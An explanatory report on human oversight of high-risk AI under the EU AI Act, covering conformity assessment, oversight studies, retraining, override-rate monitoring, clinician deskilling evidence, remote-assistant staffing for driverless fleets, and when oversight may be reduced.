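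They also name the sources of risk behind the requirements. Those they trace to Article 14 include a missing stop function and a missing way to intervene, and an examiner can check for both by using the product. Other sources, including automation bias, insufficient understanding of the system and insufficient skill, depend on the person who will do the job. An examiner can inspect the product for the rest, such as an unsuitable interface or unsuitable monitoring options, but needs some idea of the overseer to decide what is suitable.

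The count of eight depends on judgement. Four raters from AI engineering and research classified the requirements, with votes weighted by confidence. Their agreement on which requirements concern AI-specific risks was 0.61, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. That just reached the threshold the researchers had set, and one pair of raters agreed at only 0.46. All four worked for the same institution. Schnitzer and colleagues accept that lawyers or specialists in other fields might classify the requirements differently, and say that their list of risks is a starting point, not a compliance checklist. Still, a different panel would have to disagree with these raters a great deal to conclude that Article 14 is mainly about paperwork.

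### What it takes to examine people

A notified body needs staff who know how to study people where oversight depends on them. These staff have to recognise that 300 scans read by five radiologists are not 300 independent trials, or that a high detection rate may come with many false alarms. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have personnel with knowledge of AI systems, data and the Act's requirements, but it does not mention human factors.

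The July amendment added a list of codes for the kinds of system that a notified body may assess. The codes cover product laws, biometric uses, and technologies such as systems that process images, systems that learn from their environment, and agents. No code covers competence in human-machine interaction. An authority could designate a body to assess image-processing medical AI because it employs skilled computer vision engineers, even if none of them has run a study with users.

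Such a study also takes a lot of time. If the 29 radiologists needed to rule out a miss rate of 10% each work one simulated eight-hour shift, that is 232 hours of their time before anyone analyses the results. A notified body will rarely run such a study itself and will more often review one that the provider has run. It should see the plan before the study starts, because changing the participants or the planted errors afterwards would mean repeating the study.

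People who have used the product for months would be the most informative test participants, but a new product has no such users. The provider can test people who have used a similar tool, but they may have learned to watch for faults that the new tool does not have. The July amendment helps somewhat by extending the Act's rules on pre-sale testing in real-world conditions to Section A products and letting member states set up a similar scheme for Section B. A provider could use a trial in two hospitals to observe overseers over several months, as long as it also follows the rules for clinical studies.

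Even with good data, the examiner has no agreed pass mark. In the earlier example, an overseer corrected 65% of the planted errors in time. One notified body might accept this because a timer protects the remaining patients, while another might refuse because 35% sounds alarming. The examiner could start with the provider's own calculation and check what miss rate it assumes, whether the test supports that rate, and whether the rate makes the residual risk acceptable. This makes the decision easier to review, but somebody still has to decide how much residual risk is acceptable.

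### A certificate before there are any staff

The law allows a system to be assessed before anyone has been appointed to oversee it, because it divides the duties between provider and deployer, and conformity assessment covers only the provider's part. Nobody certifies the overseers in a particular hospital, for example, and authorities normally examine a deployer's arrangements only after the system is in use.

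This division of responsibility makes sense because a provider with 200 customers cannot inspect every staff rota, and a hospital cannot redesign the software. Without it, a notified body would have to examine every hospital, and a change of staff might invalidate a certificate.

The same product can be safe with one customer and dangerous with another. In an invented example, each driverless forklift in a warehouse sends its supervisor five alerts an hour, and each alert takes her 45 seconds to handle. With four forklifts, she is busy for 15 minutes of every hour, so if alerts come at random, a quarter of them arrive while she is handling another. With 12 forklifts, she is busy for 45 minutes of every hour, and three quarters of new alerts have to wait. The forklift's certificate would be the same in both warehouses.

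The provider can narrow this gap by stating the conditions for which it has evidence. The instructions could limit a supervisor to four forklifts and describe the training the test participants received. The notified body can then check whether the tests match the instructions, and an inspector can later check whether the warehouse follows them.

AESIA divides the duties slightly differently and lets the deployer choose the system's level of autonomy. If a hospital can switch the CT tool from proposing a new order to reordering the list automatically, the provider should have tested oversight in both modes. Otherwise the hospital may choose a mode that no examiner has considered.

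Before using certain high-risk AI systems, public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance must assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights and describe how they will implement the oversight measures. They send the results to the market surveillance authority. This requirement covers uses in Annex III, so it would apply to a credit-scoring tool but not to the CT tool. The assessment is the deployer's own description, and the authority does not have to approve it before the system is used.

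### Are checklists good enough?

The best argument for checklists is that they cost little and help assessors treat providers alike. Two assessors who look for a stop button, a training plan and an audit trail will usually reach the same result. The December 2025 mapping was written partly because organisations in different member states had no shared set of activities, which made their compliance work hard to compare. Without a checklist, a small maker of hiring software, which has no outside examiner, may overlook many of its obligations. Checklists also protect providers from assessors who demand expensive studies without good reason.

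However, consistent assessments can still be wrong. Schnitzer and colleagues note that agreement among their own raters shows that others could repeat the classification, but not that it is correct. Assessors with the same checklist may all approve a product whose overseers miss most of its errors. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* proposes requirements for certification but concedes that ethics has no easy yes-or-no answers. Assessors can establish whether a warning is clear enough for a tired radiologist, but only by trying it with one.

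Providers will also design their systems around the certification checklist. If it includes an override but not false alarms, they will put their attention and budget into the override. The provider may then believe that it has dealt with oversight, and so may a hospital that sees the certificate.

Much of this comes from what is on the checklists, and that can change. A checklist could include the results of a study with representative overseers, including the share of errors they caught, the share of correct outputs they rejected, and the criteria set beforehand. An assessor could check in minutes that these results are there, and would need an expert only to judge whether the study was sound. For a product whose safety does not depend on a person, like the motorway emergency brake, the provider could explain why it needs no such study. If the maker of the CT tool left the item blank, the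 assessor would at least know that nobody had measured how many of its mistakes radiologists catch.

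## When may oversight be reduced, and what must be rechecked after a change?

Suppose the CT tool's maker has measured how many of the tool's errors radiologists catch, and an assessor has accepted the study. A year later the maker retrains the model on new scans. The study still shows how well radiologists caught the old model's errors, but the new model may make different ones.

The table gives invented figures for 10,000 scans. Radiologists catch 90% of the tool's errors on blurred scans because those scans are marked "check by eye". They catch only 40% on sharp scans, which carry no warning.

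| | Old model: errors | Old model: errors nobody catches | New model: errors | New model: errors nobody catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Sharp scans | 2 | 1.2 | 4 | 2.4 |
| Total | 10 | 2.0 | 5 | 2.5 |

The new model makes half as many errors, but more errors get past the radiologists because the share they catch falls from 80% to 50%. This share falls even though their skill and attention are unchanged. In practice, they may also become less attentive because they see errors half as often.

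### What to reopen after an update

According to CC-KING, some products will need regular retraining because the data they receive in use can change. Humidity may affect a sensor, a car may encounter foreign road signs, or a factory may start processing a new material. The team can retrain on a fixed schedule or when monitoring shows a decline. It then prepares the new data, trains the model, integrates it into the product, tests the product and puts it back into service. These steps do not include a test with the people who supervise the product, so the team would have to add one.

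It should also reopen the documents that depend on how the model fails.

| Artefact | What to check after retraining |
|---|---|
| Data documentation | Which scanners and patients the new data added or left out |
| Hazard analysis | Whether new kinds of error create new ways for a patient to wait too long |
| Oversight requirements | Whether the time limits and permitted miss rates still make the residual risk acceptable |
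| Interface and training | Whether the warnings and practice cases match the scans the tool now gets wrong |
| Tests with overseers | Whether the planted errors resemble the new model's errors |
| Instructions and monitoring plan | Whether hospitals need different staff, skills or measurements |

Repeating every study after every update would be too expensive. A cheaper first step is to run both models on the same recorded scans and list the scans that only the new model gets wrong. If there are few new errors and they resemble the old model's errors, the earlier evidence probably still holds. If most of the listed scans are sharp and show small bleeds, the team needs a new study of such scans, but it can keep its evidence on how fast the pager works.

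### When an update needs a new assessment

According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification to a high-risk system, even if only its current user will keep using it. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. The Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples.

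Those requirements include Article 14, so an unplanned update could be a substantial modification if it produces errors that overseers can no longer recognise, even if the new model is more accurate. This is an interpretation, and the Commission has announced guidelines on the subject. A provider that compares only the two models' accuracy would not notice that it might need a new assessment.

For systems that continue to learn after sale, the Act exempts changes from reassessment if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. This saves work, but the assessor then has to judge whether people will be able to supervise versions that do not exist yet.

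In the United States, the maker of a medical device can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. The maker can then make these changes without a new application if it follows the plan. For the CT tool, the plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the tool still finds at least 95% of bleeds.

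If that condition concerned only accuracy, the update in the opening example would pass. The maker could add a second condition, such as repeating the study with radiologists whenever the share of errors on sharp scans rises by more than a quarter. In the example this share rises from 20% to 80%, so the maker would have to repeat the study before release.

### What to track in service

Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and to use it to check that the system still complies. Deployers hold much of the data on oversight, so the provider has to agree with each hospital on what to record. The measures used in experiments with overseers, such as overrides, missed errors and response times, are also useful once the system is in service. The team should add workload, including cases per hour, alerts that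 arrive while the overseer is busy, and hours already worked.

It should break these figures down by software version, scanner and shift, because an average can hide a bad night shift. Missed errors are the hardest to count, since they are found only through later scans, complaints or repeat checks. Salgado-Criado gives the example of recruitment, where a company's records include its bad hires, but nobody learns how well a wrongly rejected candidate would have done the job.

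Overrides are much easier to count, but the override rate is an ambiguous measure of quality because it can fall when the system improves or when people stop checking. In the invented example below, the rate falls from 2% to 1% over six months.

| Per 10,000 outputs | At the start | Later, if the system improved | Later, if people stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 200 | 100 | 200 |
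| Errors caught | 160 (80%) | 80 (80%) | 80 (40%) |
| Needless overrides | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| All overrides | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 20 | 120 |

In each of the two later cases, the log shows 100 overrides, 80 of them justified. Missed errors have halved in one case and tripled in the other.

Planted test cases can distinguish the two. If the hospital plants 60 errors over several months, overseers should catch about 48 if the system improved and about 24 if they stopped checking, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The planted errors have to match the kinds the current model makes. After the update in the opening example, radiologists could do very well on planted blurred scans while missing most of the tool's new errors.

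The hospital can also ask an independent radiologist to reread a random sample of the outputs that overseers accepted. In the example, she would find about 2 errors per 1,000 outputs if the system had improved and 12 if overseers had stopped checking. Rereading takes longer than planting errors, but it can reveal a kind of error that nobody thought to plant.

The managers whom Salgado-Criado interviewed said that their teams typically examine many cases in detail at first and may trust the model too little. Once it has performed reliably for a while, the teams watch overall figures instead and risk trusting it too much. A low override rate is therefore likely to appear just when a company is looking for a reason to check less.

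### Do overseers lose their skill?

A radiologist who rarely reads a scan without the tool may also become worse at reading, and therefore at recognising the tool's errors.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to spot growths in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. It left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors got used to the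 system.

The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained statistically significant after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. When they used the AI in the later period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, less than the 28.4% they had found without it before.

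Budzyń and colleagues say only that exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. They did not assign doctors to exposure at random, so something else may have changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on the waiting list, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. At the two centres with the largest declines, the earlier rates may have been unusually high by chance. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

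Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study does not make clear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to that group. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in that study.

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers removed it. The trial measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced doctors, it was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% afterwards. The difference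 between their before and after rates was not significant once the researchers had adjusted for the patients.

Both studies can be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their study could also have missed a small loss. The inexperienced doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, so ordinary practice may have made up for any skill they lost by using AI.

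Neither study measured how well doctors catch an AI's mistakes, so the evidence on oversight is indirect. It does cast doubt on one remedy, letting overseers work without the AI on some days. The Polish doctors did almost half of their later examinations without it, and their detection rate still fell. A hospital that schedules such days should measure the results on those days rather than assume the practice preserves skill.

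### One person for many systems

Companies often reduce oversight by giving each person more systems to supervise. A supervisor with too many systems is often busy when the next alert arrives, as in the forklift example.

In another invented example, one person assists 30 driverless vehicles. Each asks for help on average once every two hours, and each request takes four minutes. That makes 15 requests an hour, which take her the full 60 minutes. But requests arrive at irregular times, and if none arrives for ten minutes while she is idle, she can't make up that time later because the following hours are full too. The queue therefore grows without limit if requests keep arriving at the same rate. In a real fleet it would eventually stop growing, but only because the waiting vehicles are stuck and send no new requests.

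If requests arrive at random and each takes exactly four minutes, queueing theory gives the average wait before help begins as

average wait = 4 minutes × ρ ÷ (2 × (1 − ρ))

where ρ is the share of her time that she is busy.

| Vehicles per person | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 24 | 80% | 8 minutes |
| 27 | 90% | 18 minutes |
| 29 | 97% | 58 minutes |
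| 30 | 100% | Grows without limit |

Going from 24 to 27 vehicles saves little in wages and more than doubles the wait. If two people share the requests from all 30, the average wait drops to under a minute. All of these waits are too long for a vehicle about to hit someone, so the vehicle has to handle emergencies by itself and stay safe while it waits.

The formula also assumes that one vehicle's need for help is independent of another's. Waymo's driverless taxis sometimes send requests for remote staff to confirm what the cars have detected. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many traffic lights went dark at once. The company said the surge in requests caused delays, and some of its cars blocked traffic. If ten cars request help at the same time, and one assistant spends four minutes on each, the last car waits 36 minutes. Staffing plans should therefore cover the worst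 plausible hour as well as an average one.

Early in 2026, Waymo told a US senator that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. If each car sent a request about every six hours and each request took four minutes, the assistants would be busy half the time. An update that doubled the number of requests would keep them busy all the time, even if it made the driving safer.

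### Taking the driver out of the taxi

Automated taxis usually start with a trained driver at the wheel. The company then removes the driver from a few cars in a small area, and later adds more cars, streets and weather conditions. Waymo opened rides without a safety driver to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Tesla started its service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and offered its first rides without one in January 2026.

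While a safety driver is still in the car, the company's crash record reflects the performance of the car and driver together. A record without crashes may mean that the car drives well or that the driver keeps taking over to prevent them. Engineers therefore simulate what would have happened if she had not taken over. A falling number of takeovers, like a falling override rate, may mean that the system has improved or that the person overseeing it has stopped watching.

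Experience without a driver is better evidence, but a company can get it only after removing the driver. Waymo reports that over about 127 million driverless miles up to September 2025, its cars had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same places. Such crashes are common enough for this comparison, but deaths are much rarer. The US has about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

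The miles also come from many software versions, and the newest may have driven only a small part of them. The company needs a reason to think that the older results still apply, as the CT tool's maker does after retraining. The comparison is also with ordinary drivers, not with the same taxi and an attentive safety driver. It can show that the taxi is safer than what people already accept on the road, but not that the safety driver adds nothing. To show that, the company would have to compare the crashes she prevents with those she causes.

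For this reason, a staged removal of oversight should limit how much harm the company can do before it learns it was wrong. Ten cars on slow streets in dry weather will produce little evidence about motorways, but a serious fault in them will hurt fewer people than the same fault in a thousand cars.

### Should oversight end when it adds more errors than it removes?

Overseers can introduce more errors by overriding correct outputs than they remove by correcting wrong ones. In the knee study by Wang and colleagues, clinicians removed far more errors than they introduced, because the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings and they corrected about two-thirds of its errors. If they kept correcting that share and wrongly changed 1% of the AI's correct diagnoses, they would introduce more errors than they removed once the AI's error rate fell below about 1.5%. A hospital that counts all errors equally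 would then do better without the clinicians' corrections.

Salgado-Criado makes a related argument against assuming that human control is safer. An operator can be ill, badly trained or pressured by unscrupulous managers, whereas an automatic monitor with fixed limits is at least predictable. He also doubts that accountability requires a person behind every decision. When a lift injures someone, the manufacturer or maintenance company may be responsible even though nobody supervised the trip.

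The calculation treats all errors as equal, but some do more harm than others. A reviewer who delays 20 patients by an hour and saves one from dying of a missed bleed adds more errors than she removes, yet most hospitals would want to keep her. Severe failures may also be too rare to appear in the data that the hospital uses to decide. In October 2023, a Cruise driverless taxi in San Francisco hit a woman after another car had knocked her into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. A human driver would probably have realised that someone was under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits about three weeks later.

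Salgado-Criado interviewed only ten managers about AI, most of them responsible for low-risk applications. In every application they described, a person was in charge of oversight, mainly because the company wanted somebody to be accountable. They also described situations that a model could not have learned about from past data, such as the pandemic, when a bank relaxed its lending rules to keep small companies alive. An error count would not capture this kind of judgement.

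These arguments concern different oversight tasks. The calculation is a good reason to stop checking individual outputs when the checks do more harm than good, counting severe errors more heavily, but a much weaker reason to leave nobody in charge of monitoring the system, changing its goals and stopping it. For example, a hospital might stop asking radiologists to confirm each change to the CT list but keep the safety officer, the planted scans and the independent rereading. In the EU, it could do so only if the provider's instructions allowed it, and the provider would still have to comply with Article 14.

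The hospital should try the change on one ward first and decide beforehand which results would require restoring the old checks. It also needs enough radiologists with the time and skill to resume them. If it has already cut their posts, it may have nobody to do the checks if the tool gets worse.
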